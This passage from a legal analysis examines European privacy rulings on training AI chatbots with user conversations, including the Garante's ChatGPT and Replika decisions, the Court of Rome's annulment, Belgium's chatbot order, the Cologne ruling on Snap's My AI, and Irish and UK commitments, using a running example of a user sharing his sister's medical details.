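On 15 February, 20 days after the charges, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission became OpenAI's lead authority. OpenAI had already announced the change to its users, and ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* described it as an apparent effort to reduce friction with European regulators. The Garante still continued with most of its case and adopted decision 755 on 2 November 2024.

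The Garante's finding on training rests on the GDPR's principle of accountability, which requires a company to be able to prove that it complies with the law. OpenAI said it had relied on legitimate interest, but its lawyers began writing up the necessary assessment on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February, 86 days after ChatGPT's launch. The Garante found no earlier document that identified a legal basis. It concluded that OpenAI had not shown that it had identified one before processing people's data for training.

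OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected it to become a major consumer product. In its view, the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and were using it as a service. The Garante rejected this because the legal test is whether the company intended to offer a service to people in the EU. OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use chatbot online for the whole world, so the GDPR applied from the first day.

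The Garante declared the processing unlawful, but it did not decide whether legitimate interest could ever justify training a model like this. It treated that question as a continuing matter and referred it to Ireland. If OpenAI had completed and dated the same assessment in October 2022, it would have had a good defence to this charge, even if it had trained its models in the same way.

The finding also fits users' chats better than text from the web. OpenAI received the first ChatGPT conversations on launch day, so it could have assessed its legal basis before collecting any. It had already gathered web pages and trained models on them in the United States, and it argued that the GDPR did not apply to it at that time. The Garante treated the launch as the start of the processing, which fits poorly with training that OpenAI had already finished.

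### Web text and users' chats

OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of its pretraining data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages, and that the rest was licensed from other companies or produced internally. It said it left out websites with large amounts of personal data, but could not exclude such data altogether because the model needed it to learn how language works and to understand users' questions.

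OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations for fine-tuning. It said that it first separated the conversations from users' accounts and ran a filter to remove identifiers, and that human reviewers then excluded any prompts that still contained identifying or sensitive information.

| | Text from the web | Users' chats |
|---|---|---|
| Information before the ban | Nothing in the privacy policy about training | General wording about improving services, and a pop-up about human review |
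| Opt-out before the ban | None for people who did not use ChatGPT | Through customer support, and from February 2023 through an online form |
| Legal basis required in April 2023 | Not specified | Consent or legitimate interest, but not contract |
| Opt-out required in April 2023 | An online tool open to users and non-users | An easily accessible tool, if OpenAI relied on legitimate interest |

The Garante took the lack of information for non-users especially seriously. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, but the web text used to train it potentially concerned the country's entire population. OpenAI replied that it had published more than 170 posts, research papers and other documents about its work since 2016. The Garante said that ordinary people had no reason to look for them.

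Users had more information, but the Garante still considered it inadequate. The privacy policy was available only in English and said that OpenAI used personal data to improve its services and conduct research. The Garante did not think users would understand from this that their conversations helped train a generative model. South Korea's regulator had rejected Scatter Lab's phrase "new service development" for a similar reason, but it treated the vague wording as a failure to obtain consent, while the Garante treated OpenAI's as a failure to inform people. ChatGPT also showed a pop-up saying that trainers might review conversations, but the Garante held that such a notice could only supplement a proper privacy policy.

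Anna, whose text message Ben pasted into a chatbot, does not fit easily into either category, because she is not a user and her message was never on the web. The condition on objections covered personal data that OpenAI had obtained from someone else, so its wording could include the message Ben pasted. In decision 755, however, the Garante discussed non-users as people whose information was publicly available online.

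Even if Anna objected, OpenAI might not find her message. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) concerns a person who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all their personal data used in training, and later complained to the Dutch regulator. OpenAI explained that it could search its training data for a specific identifier, such as a verified email address, but had no index of people, so it could not find every passage about someone. It found no match for the person's email address. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. These promises would help Ben more than Anna, because her message is in his account and may contain nothing that a search could match to her.

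### The fine and the question of deletion

The Garante divided the €15 million fine into three parts. It imposed €9 million for the failures on legal basis, information and age checks, which it treated as linked. It added €5.68 million for the inadequate information campaign, which breached one of the conditions of April 2023, and €320,000 for not reporting the leak to Italy.

The fine came to about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of roughly €948 million. The legal maximum of 4% would have been about €38 million. OpenAI could have settled by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court. In a commentary for the Cross-Border Data Forum, the legal scholar Theodore Christakis wrote that the main findings were hard to dispute. But he also questioned the size of the fine, which was not far below the €20 million penalty on Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass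 biometric surveillance.

OpenAI also had to run a new six-month information campaign, whose content the Garante would approve in advance. The campaign had to explain how OpenAI collected data from users and non-users for training, and how people could object or ask for deletion. Garante Privacy (2024) announced the fine and the campaign on 20 December.

The Garante did not order OpenAI to delete its training data or any model. In decision 755, it explained that it had already ordered corrective measures in April 2023. Those measures required OpenAI to delete data only for individuals who asked, and did not require it to retrain a model without the data it had used before the ban.

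At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI said that when someone asked for deletion, it kept the information out of ChatGPT's replies and filtered it out of the data for future models. It also argued that personal data "dematerialise" once a program has converted the text into tokens, the numbered fragments that a language model processes. Scatter Lab had made a similar argument about its vectors, with the same weakness. The Garante recorded OpenAI's argument but did not rule on it.

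### Why the Court of Rome annulled the decision

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. The challenge automatically suspended the information campaign. On 21 March 2025, the court also suspended the fine, provided that OpenAI supplied a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026, Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that her full reasons became available on 28 May.

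The Tribunale di Roma (2026) accepted OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. The GDPR gives cross-border cases to the lead authority, but it has no explicit rule for a company that acquires its first EU establishment while a national regulator is investigating it. The court therefore relied on Opinion 8/2019 of the European Data Protection Board, which is not binding but which the court considered an authoritative guide to interpretation.

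According to the opinion, a company that creates its main or only EU establishment during a case becomes entitled to deal with a single lead authority. Any pending case must then move to that authority, which continues it in cooperation with the other regulators concerned. A change of establishment after the final decision makes no difference.

Under this rule, the court found, the Garante was entitled to bring its charges in January 2024. But it had not reached a final decision when Ireland became the lead authority on 15 February, so it should have transferred the case immediately and had no power to impose a fine that November.

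The Garante's defence depended on a distinction between completed and continuing infringements. OpenAI's failure to report the leak, for example, was complete once the 72 hours had passed in March 2023. ChatGPT's false statements about people were a continuing infringement, because OpenAI was still trying to reduce them. The Garante had sent the charge about false statements to Ireland, along with the question of whether legitimate interest could justify training. It argued that it could keep jurisdiction over the completed infringements because there had been no lead authority when OpenAI committed them. It also noted that the Board's opinion dealt "mainly" with continuing infringements.

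The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". The Board had long infringements mainly in mind because a company is more likely to acquire or move an establishment during one. The court found no legal basis for treating completed infringements differently.

It also thought the distinction would be hard to apply. Regulators would have to decide whether an infringement had ended, which is part of the substance of a case, before they knew who had the power to hear it. Several regulators could end up with parts of the same case, as had happened here. Other national authorities investigating the same conduct by OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland.

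The Garante had also invoked the principle that the law in force at the time of an infringement governs it. The court considered this irrelevant because the law had not changed between 2022 and 2024, although the facts had when OpenAI acquired an Irish establishment. The court also found that none of the exceptions that let another regulator act applied, including those for urgent temporary measures and for cases that substantially affect people in only one country.

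Decision 755 partly supports the court's concern about uncertainty. The Garante classified the failures on legal basis, information and age checks as complete on the day ChatGPT was launched, but when it calculated the fine, it described them as lasting four months and ending with its own ban. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary, however, cites a footnote in the report of a European taskforce on ChatGPT. The taskforce wrote there that regulators should transfer pending cases about continuing infringements, which fits the Garante's reading better than the court's.

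Because the first ground was enough to annul the decision, the court did not examine the other nine. These included whether the GDPR applied from launch day, whether OpenAI had identified a legal basis in time, whether it had informed people properly, and whether the fine was too high. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. It annulled only decision 755, so its ruling did not extend to the ban and conditions of 2023.

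### What has happened to the case since

The Garante could challenge the ruling before Italy's Court of Cassation, but no appeal had become public by early December 2026. The Garante has removed decision 755 from its website and describes the removal as temporary.

Ireland's position is also unclear. The Garante told the court that it had already sent the Irish Data Protection Commission its files on the continuing infringements. On the court's reasoning, the Commission should have received the rest of the case as well. It does not appear to have published any decision on the Italian file. The Dutch complaint about training data ended in Ireland as a settlement. The Commission treated the complaint as withdrawn when the complainant, who had earlier expressed dissatisfaction, did not reply to its final message. It made no finding on whether the training was lawful.

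Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) argues that Ireland may have no power to act on the completed infringements. A lead authority gets its power from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. If the Garante lost jurisdiction over the case in February 2024 and Ireland could not take it over, no regulator can penalise what happened at the launch. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

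They also accuse the Court of Rome of discarding the distinction between completed and continuing infringements without examining it. This goes too far, since the court gave several reasons. But they are right that it did not explain how Ireland could penalise conduct that ended before 2024. The Board's opinion says that the lead authority continues a transferred case, which suggests that the Board expected the power to penalise to move too. It is much less certain that this includes infringements that had already ended, because the Board was writing mainly about continuing ones.

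The answer matters for other companies that launch in Europe without an office there. Christakis and Monga give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately. If DeepSeek set up an EU establishment and had it recognised a month before one of them issued a fine, that fine and every other one still pending would fail under the Court of Rome's reasoning. Setting up an establishment after a final decision would not help. The Garante has also fined the makers of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, the latter €158,000 in July 2026 according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. Neither company could use OpenAI's successful argument by opening an EU office now.

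## Italy's fine on the Replika companion app

On 10 April 2025, the Garante fined Luka, the San Francisco company behind the companion chatbot Replika. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for each way it used people's chats, including the development of its language model. As in the ChatGPT case, the Garante did not decide whether the training itself was lawful. It left that question to a second investigation.

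### What users tell Replika

Replika has been available since 2017. Users can set up their virtual companion as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Luka advertised the app as a way to understand one's feelings, calm anxiety and look for love, so sharing intimate details is a normal part of using it.

Replika's *Privacy Policy* (2023), the version in force when the Garante intervened, lists what Luka collected from the chats, including facts about the user's life, a history of the user's moods, and the people the user mentioned. For those people, Luka might hold a name, their relationship to the user, and a "Face Recognition fingerprint", which helped the software recognise them in photos. If Ben told Replika about Anna's biopsy and sent a picture of her, Luka could end up with a small profile of Anna even though she had never used the app.

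In the same policy, Luka discouraged users from sharing medical information, but the app's design encouraged it. Replika's undated blog post *Creating a safe Replika experience* describes a "Get Help" button with options such as "I am having a panic attack" and "I have negative thoughts". The app also sometimes asked users how a conversation had made them feel.

Replika's current *Privacy Policy* forbids users to share other people's personal data. Users who do so anyway are "solely responsible" for making sure that those people receive the privacy notice. Users are unlikely to send the notice to people they mention in a chat, and Luka cannot transfer its own legal duties towards those people through a clause in its agreement with users.

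### How Luka used the chats to develop its model

Luka's own documents show that it used chats to train its models, although its accounts differ in detail. According to the 2023 policy, it used text messages to display the chat history, to synchronise it across devices, and "to train Replika machine learning models". It also sent de-identified parts of conversations to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform where companies pay people to label data. But Luka stated in the same policy that it did not share conversations with any other company.

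The blog post describes a language model trained on more than 100 million dialogues. Luka originally used open data from the web and later began training on user feedback as well. Users could give a reply a thumbs up or down, or mark it as offensive, and Luka used these votes to fine-tune the model. The post does not give the share of the dialogues that came from users.

Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that imposed the fine, summarises Luka's fullest account of how it used people's messages, which it gave in a letter to the Garante on 8 May 2023. Luka distinguished between "Chatbot Interaction", which meant using a person's messages to answer that person, and "Model Development". For model development, it used people's reactions to individual replies and their ratings of whole conversations. It also used snippets of the conversations, because a thumbs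 down is hard to interpret without the exchange that led to it. Luka said it removed names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers from the snippets and shuffled them randomly before use.

Luka told the Garante that it relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis for Model Development, but also that it did not use personal data for it. A company needs a legal basis only for using personal data. Both statements can still be true if Luka needed one only to turn personal chats into de-identified snippets, which is itself a use of personal data.

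Removing identifiers would not by itself have made the snippets anonymous. The Garante recorded Luka's account but made no finding on whether the de-identification worked.

### The block of February 2023

On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT ban, the Garante's president ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) shows that he was mainly concerned about children. Journalists who tested Replika had reported that it gave minors entirely unsuitable replies, and app store reviewers had complained about sexual content. Users needed only a name, an email address and a gender to register, and the chatbot did not block them even if they said they were underage.

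Luka's rules on age were also inconsistent. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17, while its terms of service banned children under 13 and let older teenagers use it with a parent's permission. Luka later told the Garante that the minimum age was 18.

The president also objected that the privacy policy was too vague for anyone to identify the legal basis of each use of data. He ruled out contract as a basis for children, because minors in Italy cannot validly make a contract for a service like this. Since Luka had no way to tell children from adults, he applied the block to every user in Italy.

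Luka cut off access from Italy. In June 2023, the Garante agreed to suspend the block on six conditions. Luka had to show users an updated privacy policy before they registered, add an age gate, and stop rejected users from immediately trying another date of birth. It also had to give people a simple way to object to the use of their data or have it deleted. The last two conditions required plans for keeping minors out and for letting users report inappropriate content.

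None of the conditions required Luka to change its training methods or remove data from its model. The condition on inappropriate content may even have given Luka more data for model development. The Garante suggested letting users flag replies and give feedback on a session. Six weeks earlier, Luka had listed such flags and feedback, along with snippets of the surrounding conversations, among its sources for Model Development.

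### The three findings

The Garante sent Luka formal charges on 27 February 2024. It assessed the company's conduct as of 2 February 2023, the day of the block. Luka neither answered the charges nor asked for a hearing, so the Garante relied largely on what the company had sent it in 2023.

The Garante first found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for each separate use of people's data. In its policy, Luka stated that it processed data when this was necessary for the service, when the user had consented, or when it was "otherwise authorized to do so under the data protection laws". The Garante held that this general list was not enough because nobody could match the grounds to particular uses. The policy gave no legal basis for developing the language model.

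The legal basis matters because people's rights depend on it. They can withdraw consent at any time, and they can object to a use based on legitimate interest, but neither right applies to a use that is necessary for a contract. Without knowing which basis Luka relies on for training, Ben cannot tell how to stop it.

Luka's best evidence was its data protection impact assessment, a document in which a company examines the risks of its data use. In it, Luka named contract as the legal basis for running the chatbot and legitimate interest as the basis for developing the model. But the document was undated and unsigned, so it could not prove that Luka had chosen these legal bases before 2 February 2023. It also contained no arguments on any of the three steps of the legitimate-interest test. OpenAI's assessment did have a date, but it showed that the company had started too late.

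The second finding was that Luka's privacy policy did not adequately inform users. The policy was available only in English, did not specify how long Luka kept the data, and could mislead people about data transfers to the United States and about automated decisions. Luka told children under 13 not to submit data but did not make clear that the service was for adults only.

The Garante also held that the policy did not set out the separate purposes of running the chatbot and developing the model. This is slightly too harsh, since Luka did mention training its models, though in the same table entry as displaying and synchronising the chat history, where a user could easily have missed it.

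The third finding was that Luka had no age checks, either at registration or during use. Luka maintained that its mobile app had already had an age gate, but the Garante's findings contradicted this. The Garante treated the lack of checks partly as a breach of data minimisation. Under that principle, a company should process only the data it needs, and a service meant for adults does not need children's data.

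The three findings relate to model development to different degrees.

| Finding | Running the chatbot | Developing the model | Order in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal basis identified for each use | Yes | Yes | None, because Luka had since amended its policy |
| Deficient privacy policy | Yes | Yes, because it did not present development as a separate purpose | Correct the remaining defects |
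| No age checks | Yes | Indirectly, because children's chats could become development data | Improve the checks |

The Garante made no finding on special category data. Its president had cited the GDPR's rule on such data when he blocked the app, but the charges a year later did not include it. Luka had argued in March 2023 that it did not collect sensitive data, and that users who volunteered such data gave explicit consent by doing so. Mozilla Foundation's privacy review, *Replika*, quotes a version of the app's policy with a similar clause. The argument is weak, because someone who tells a chatbot about their depression has not explicitly agreed to anything else the company might do with that message. Belgium's regulator has addressed sensitive conversations in its own case against a chatbot app.

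### A new policy, but no change to the model

In February 2024, Luka published a policy that gave a legal basis for each use. The Garante considered that this remedied the first violation and ordered nothing further on it. It gave Luka 30 days to correct the rest of the policy and the age checks, which were still easy to defeat. A child who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter the real one and keep using the app. Someone who failed the age check could also get in by using a private browsing window and a made-up email address.

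Luka did not have to delete any chats or alter its model. If the Garante's approach survives the appeal, a developer must choose a legal basis for each use before it starts, keep dated proof of the choice, and tell users about it. Meeting this duty costs very little, but it does not make the chosen basis valid. A policy published in 2024 also could not give users a say over chats Luka had already used.

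*The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a policy analysis of romantic AI platforms, calls for consent mechanisms that account for users' emotional dependency and the irreversibility of model training. The Garante's order addressed neither. A user attached to a Replika companion may accept almost any new terms to keep it, however clearly Luka writes them.

The Garante published its reasoning on the violations but cut the passages on the fine, because Luka had appealed. The €5 million figure comes from the Garante's press release of 19 May 2025 and a summary by the European Data Protection Board. Neither explains how the Garante calculated the amount or divided it among the three findings. The fine is a quarter of the €20 million maximum that the GDPR sets for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million.

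### The second investigation

The Garante did not explain in detail why it left the lawfulness of training to a separate case, but the likely reason is the scope of its charges. It had accused Luka of failing to identify a legal basis by a certain date, and it could decide this without considering whether legitimate interest would have been valid. To decide that as well, it would have needed much more information about the data and the safeguards than Luka's short account contained.

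The new investigation covers the whole life cycle of the AI system behind Replika. The Garante began by asking Luka how it had assessed the risks and protected people's data while developing and training the model. It also asked what types of data Luka had used and whether it had anonymised or pseudonymised them. No result was public by early December 2026.

Much of the case could depend on whether the snippets were truly anonymous. If they were, the GDPR would apply to Luka's collection and preparation of them but not to the training. If people were still identifiable, Luka would also need a legal basis for the training, and an exception for any special category data.

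According to its current policy, Luka still takes "small portions" of messages, anonymises them immediately, and uses them to train its own safety algorithms and improve the chatbot. It relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis. Users can object to prevent future use of their messages, but if the anonymisation works, Luka could not find and remove the snippets it has already taken from them.

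In the policy, Luka also promises to process sensitive information in messages solely to generate replies and provide the app's core functions. That promise may be hard to keep, because to train on portions of those messages, Luka would first have to filter out every sensitive remark, and people use the app to discuss their moods and relationships.

Replika's system may have changed since the Garante began its inquiries. In March 2023, Luka said it had designed its own models to respond to users. It now also sends conversation data to outside AI providers, which generate replies and are barred by contract from training on the data. The Garante could therefore reach a decision about a model that Luka no longer uses.

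### Luka's appeal

The Garante's website still described the appeal as pending in May 2026, and no ruling had become public by early December. Luka's grounds of appeal are not public either. According to Pollina's Reuters report, *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million*, the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the fine.

In its letter of May 2023, Luka claimed to have an establishment in the Netherlands, where some of its staff helped make decisions about its language models and data processing. If so, the Dutch regulator should have led the case. The Garante rejected the claim because Luka had not named the Dutch company or supplied any document proving it existed. Luka's privacy policy and terms of service did not mention the company either.

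In 2023 Luka told the Garante that it did not need a representative in the EU because it had an establishment there. If it could prove this in court, it could rely on the reasoning with which the Tribunale di Roma annulled the ChatGPT fine. The claim is harder to prove now because Luka's current privacy policy names a representative in Brussels under Article 27 of the GDPR, which applies to companies with no establishment in the EU.

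## Belgium's order to a chatbot app over sensitive conversations

In a decision published on 17 November 2026, Belgium's data protection authority ruled on whether a company may train a model on people's chatbot conversations without their consent, a question that Italy's Garante had twice left open. It held that the company behind an app for making personalised chatbots could rely on legitimate interest to train on ordinary conversations. To train on special category data, such as messages about a user's health, the company needed explicit consent, which it did not have.

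The Autorité de protection des données (2026) gave its main reasons for the order in *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* but did not name the app. The authority was responding to a complaint that the company had no valid legal basis for using people's data to train and run its chatbots.

### What an app like this collects

Dewitte and De Ketelaere (2023), in *Complaint against Chai Research Corp*, asked the same authority to investigate the American company behind Chai, an app where users design and share chatbots. The authority's announcement did not name Chai, and its description also fits other apps, so the two cases may be unrelated. The complaint is still a useful account of how such an app handles conversations.

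On Chai, the user gave a chatbot a name, an opening message, a description of the scene and a "memory" of details to keep between conversations. The app appeared to send these settings to a language model along with each message. The chatbot adjusted its replies to the user's reactions and remembered what the user had told it. A co-founder said in 2022 that the app processed 300 million messages a month and that its audience was mostly teenagers.

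According to Dewitte and De Ketelaere, Chai's privacy policy did not mention the content of these conversations. It listed several legal bases without linking any to a particular use, as Luka had done with Replika. Dewitte's *The risks of AI companion chatbots* quotes one of the company's founders acknowledging on Reddit that they had "not thought about" privacy. The two complainants considered consent the most suitable legal basis for using the conversations, but the Belgian authority has now taken a different view for ordinary messages.

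### Why the ordinary conversations passed

The authority applied the legitimate-interest test to the ordinary conversations. It thought it was legitimate and necessary for the company to improve its model so that the chatbots' replies would be more coherent and the exchanges more relevant. It also thought that chatbot users can reasonably expect this, and that the company had several safeguards in place to protect their rights.

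A developer that wants to rely on the Belgian decision should be ready to show why volunteers' conversations, or conversations without personal details, would not be enough, because improving a chatbot does not by itself prove that using private conversations was necessary.

The point about expectations is hard to reconcile with the authority's finding that the company had not been transparent enough about using conversations, whether ordinary or sensitive, to run and train the chatbots. If users expected the training without being properly told about it, that was presumably because they knew that chatbot makers generally learn from conversations. This is plausible for someone who signs up in 2026, when all the leading American developers do so, but less so for someone who signed up in early 2023, when the Garante did not think ChatGPT's users would understand from the privacy policy that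 their chats helped train a model.

Users may also expect the company to use their conversations more narrowly than it does. Someone who tells a chatbot to stop making jokes expects it to remember, but may not expect the company to use the same exchange to adjust a model that answers everyone else.

The authority accepted legitimate interest only in this specific context, so other developers should not assume that it would accept their reliance on it. Inspectors at the Autorité de protection des données write in its *Rapport annuel 2025* that AI developers who rely on legitimate interest cannot always show that they have weighed it against people's interests. In some cases, people found it difficult or impossible to exercise their right to object. A company whose opt-out does not work would have trouble arguing that its safeguards are adequate.

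### A reprimand, a deadline and a daily penalty

The authority reprimanded the company and gave it four months to bring its training on sensitive conversations into line with the GDPR and to properly inform users about that training. After that, the company must pay €1,000 a day for each of the two failings it has not corrected.

The authority did not fine the company. It said it had taken account of measures the company had already adopted, including a new privacy policy for ordinary data, and that the order would let the company continue this work. Its inspectors had some success with a similar approach in 2025, when they persuaded an unnamed American company with a conversational AI app to make privacy changes and appoint a representative in the EU.

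The penalty is small. If the company ignored both parts of the order for a year after the deadline, it would owe €730,000, whereas Luka's fine for Replika was €5 million. The Belgian authority has set much higher daily penalties for less intimate data. Chambers reports that in 2024 it threatened the publisher Mediahuis with €25,000 a day for each website with uncorrected cookie banners. A company with large revenues might find €2,000 a day cheaper than losing training data, although ignoring a regulator's order itself breaches the GDPR and can lead to a fine.

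In its announcement, the authority did not require the company to delete sensitive conversations it had already collected, or to retrain or withdraw any model. The company could apparently comply by asking for consent or by leaving sensitive messages out of its next training run, while still offering a model trained on earlier sensitive messages. Developers often build a new version of a model by training the existing weights further, and a version built this way could keep some of what the old one learned from those messages.

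The parties had 30 days to appeal, and that period was still running in early December 2026. Appeals go to the Market Court in Brussels. In 2025 the court ruled in 25 appeal proceedings and annulled 13 of the authority's decisions in whole or in part, according to act legal's *Belgian DPA annual report 2025*.

### Snap and the data it said it did not want

Two months earlier, on 17 September 2026, the Regional Court of Cologne in Germany had ruled against Snap Group Limited in a case involving sensitive chatbot conversations. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations had sued the company, which contracts with Snapchat's users in Germany. The case concerned My AI, a chatbot based on ChatGPT inside the Snapchat app, which people can use from the age of 13. Snap used what they typed to decide whether to show ads in My AI, and which ones.

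Snap argued that it processed only non-sensitive data and did not intend to collect anything else. It said that users who shared sensitive facts against its advice were forcing the data on it. de lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026), an article on a German privacy law blog, explains that the court rejected this because neither the wording of the GDPR nor the case law of the EU's Court of Justice makes the special category rule depend on a company's intent. Snap had also indirectly admitted that it processed sensitive data by arguing that users had forced it on the company.

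Snap's chatbot, My AI, told new users that they could ask it all sorts of questions, which in the court's view encouraged them to share personal information. Snap advised users against sharing sensitive information but did not prohibit it, and the advice was on a subpage of its privacy site that most users would never see. Snap did not claim to have anyone's explicit consent. Users had clicked "ok" on a notice before their first chat, but the court held that this was not valid consent even for ordinary data.

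The order is narrow. Rijo (2026) reports in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* that it bars Snap from using personal data from My AI for advertising in the way the notice describes without a legal basis. Snap risks a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. Documents that the consumer federation published in September do not indicate whether the company has appealed.

The case was about advertising, but much of the reasoning also applies to training. The special category rule covers every use of sensitive data, and the court's answer to Snap's main defence did not depend on the purpose. Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*, accordingly summarises the ruling as requiring AI chatbot companies in general to get explicit consent to process sensitive data, even if users volunteer it. The Belgian authority reached the same conclusion specifically for training.

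### Can a company avoid data it never asked for?

Companies have a reasonable complaint about this rule, because they cannot fully control what people type into a text box. The article on de lege data points out that job applicants mention disabilities in cover letters and customers describe their illnesses in service chats. If companies needed explicit consent before receiving such messages, almost any business with a contact form would sometimes break the law.

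This argument is convincing about receiving sensitive data, but much less so about reusing it. An employer can't avoid reading about a disability in a cover letter, but it can avoid adding the letter to a training set. Similarly, a chatbot has to process an unexpected remark about depression to answer it, but training on that remark months later is the company's choice. The Belgian order is consistent with this difference, since it concerns the training and what users learn about it, and does not stop the chatbots from replying to sensitive messages.

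The argument is even weaker for companion apps. A company that offers people a virtual friend or partner can predict that they will talk about their health and love lives, even if it never asks about them.

### Sorting a million messages

A company that wants to use ordinary conversations without consent has to separate them from the sensitive ones. This is hard because the special category includes information that someone could use to infer a sensitive fact. A program can easily detect health information in "I have diabetes", but detecting it in "Where do I keep my insulin on the flight?" requires some medical knowledge. A man who asks what to buy his husband for their anniversary reveals his sexual orientation without stating it. Sometimes only a combination of messages is revealing, such as a question about eating before dawn followed by one about the date of Eid.

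Suppose a company has a million messages, of which 50,000 (5%) are sensitive. A filter that catches 95% of the sensitive messages would leave 2,500 in the training set, and one that catches 99% would leave 500. Chai's co-founder claimed that its app handles 300 million messages a month. At the same rates, the first filter would miss 750,000 sensitive messages every month.

The filter will also wrongly flag some ordinary messages. If it flags 2% of the 950,000, the company loses 19,000 messages that it could lawfully have used. Making the filter catch more sensitive messages usually increases these false alarms.

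If someone sends 20 messages about an illness, a filter that catches 95% of such messages has only a 36% chance of catching all 20, assuming its errors are independent. The company could instead discard a whole conversation whenever the filter flags any message in it. This would lose far more ordinary text, but the person's conversation would get through only if the filter missed all 20 messages. In practice the errors are not independent, because the filter may miss every message from someone who only hints at an illness.

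The GDPR does not set a share of sensitive messages that a company may miss. In a 2023 judgment on Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole dataset, even if only one item is sensitive. The Cologne court relied on that judgment and applied the stricter rule to sensitive and ordinary data that Snap had collected together.

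A strict reading of this would leave little of the Belgian distinction, because a chatbot receives both kinds of data through the same text box. A company's best reply is that it collects messages to answer them, that training is a separate use, and that it filters out sensitive messages before training. This is a fair reading, but it makes the legality of the whole training set depend on the filter, and it is unclear how many sensitive messages a court would allow the filter to miss. The filter also has to process every sensitive message to recognise it, which is itself a use of special category data.

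The first draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 proposal to amend several digital laws, would have let AI developers keep some leftover special category data if they had taken suitable measures to avoid collecting it and removed what they found. This would have helped with the 2,500 missed messages, but not with a company that had never tried to filter. The change was controversial enough that in March 2026 a committee of the Dutch parliament sought advice on its effect on fundamental rights. The request specifically mentioned the GDPR's legal bases and its special category rule (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

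Under the current rule, a company could avoid much of the sorting by asking every user for explicit consent to train on their conversations and leaving out everyone who does not agree. The request would have to explain that the messages may reveal matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation. Users would have to agree through a clear statement and be free to refuse without losing access to the app. Many people would refuse or ignore the question. Under the Belgian decision, the company could still use their ordinary messages, but it would then need the filter again.

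### When the illness is someone else's

However the company words its consent request, Ben cannot consent for his sister Anna to the use of details about her biopsy, and the company has no way to ask her. The Belgian authority discussed users' sensitive data and consent in its announcement, so it did not settle what the company should do about people like Anna.

Some facts also concern two people. If a man tells a chatbot about an argument with his boyfriend, the message reveals both men's sexual orientation. If a user writes that he and his mother carry the same gene for breast cancer, he discloses her genetic data along with his own. He can consent for himself but not for his mother, and an engineer can't remove her data without changing what the sentence means.

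A company could exclude sensitive facts about third parties even when the user has consented, but it would then need a filter that identifies whom a message is about as well as whether it is sensitive. "She starts chemo on Monday" might refer to the user's sister, a dog or a character in a story. On an app where people act out scenes with invented characters, the last is common, and often the text would not show who is meant.

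Removing the link to real people is more promising. Ben's message identifies Anna mainly because it is connected to his account. If the company takes a single sentence out of the conversation, removes the names and discards the connection to his account, the sentence says only that somebody's sister has a biopsy on Thursday. If nobody can trace this back to Anna, it is no longer personal data and the company does not need her consent. The method is much less reliable for long conversations, because a relative may recognise her from a job, a town and a family quarrel. The Belgian inspectors also do not accept the word "anonymisation" as proof, and they found that some organisations claimed to use anonymised data without properly documenting their methods or the remaining risks.

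Telling users not to write about other people, as Luka does in Replika's current policy, is unlikely to be enough. The Cologne court gave little weight to Snap's advice about sensitive information, even though Snap was advising users about their own information.

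## Irish and British commitments from large technology companies

On 4 December 2026, less than three weeks after the Belgian decision, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several large technology companies had dropped plans to train AI models on private messages. Belgium's regulator had let a company train on ordinary chatbot conversations without consent, but the DPC told the companies that training on private messages does not comply with the GDPR, and it made no exception for messages that contain nothing sensitive.

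Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) spent some weeks in talks with companies for which it is the lead authority, and they promised to change their plans. It announced no fine, order or formal inquiry. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had obtained promises from ten AI developers two months earlier. Neither regulator has published much detail about what the companies must now do.

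### Why the DPC objected

The companies planned to train on data that AI agents and similar tools extracted from users' connected email and direct message accounts. The DPC considers the scale of this access unprecedented, and it stressed that much of the data comes from people who write to the user. These people are unlikely to know that an agent is involved or that it could process their messages. In the DPC's view, training on such data seriously intrudes on the private lives of both users and non-users.

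The DPC did not publish a full legal analysis, but the legitimate-interest test suggests how it could have reached this conclusion. Suppose Ben connects an AI agent to his mailbox, which contains a message from his sister Anna about her biopsy. Improving the agent is a real and lawful interest. Necessity is harder to show, because the company could train on emails donated by volunteers or written by its own staff. It is harder still to show that Anna's interests don't override the company's, because she was writing to her brother and had no reason to expect a technology company to train on her words. The usual safeguards are a clear notice and an easy opt-out, but the company would offer them to Ben and not to Anna.

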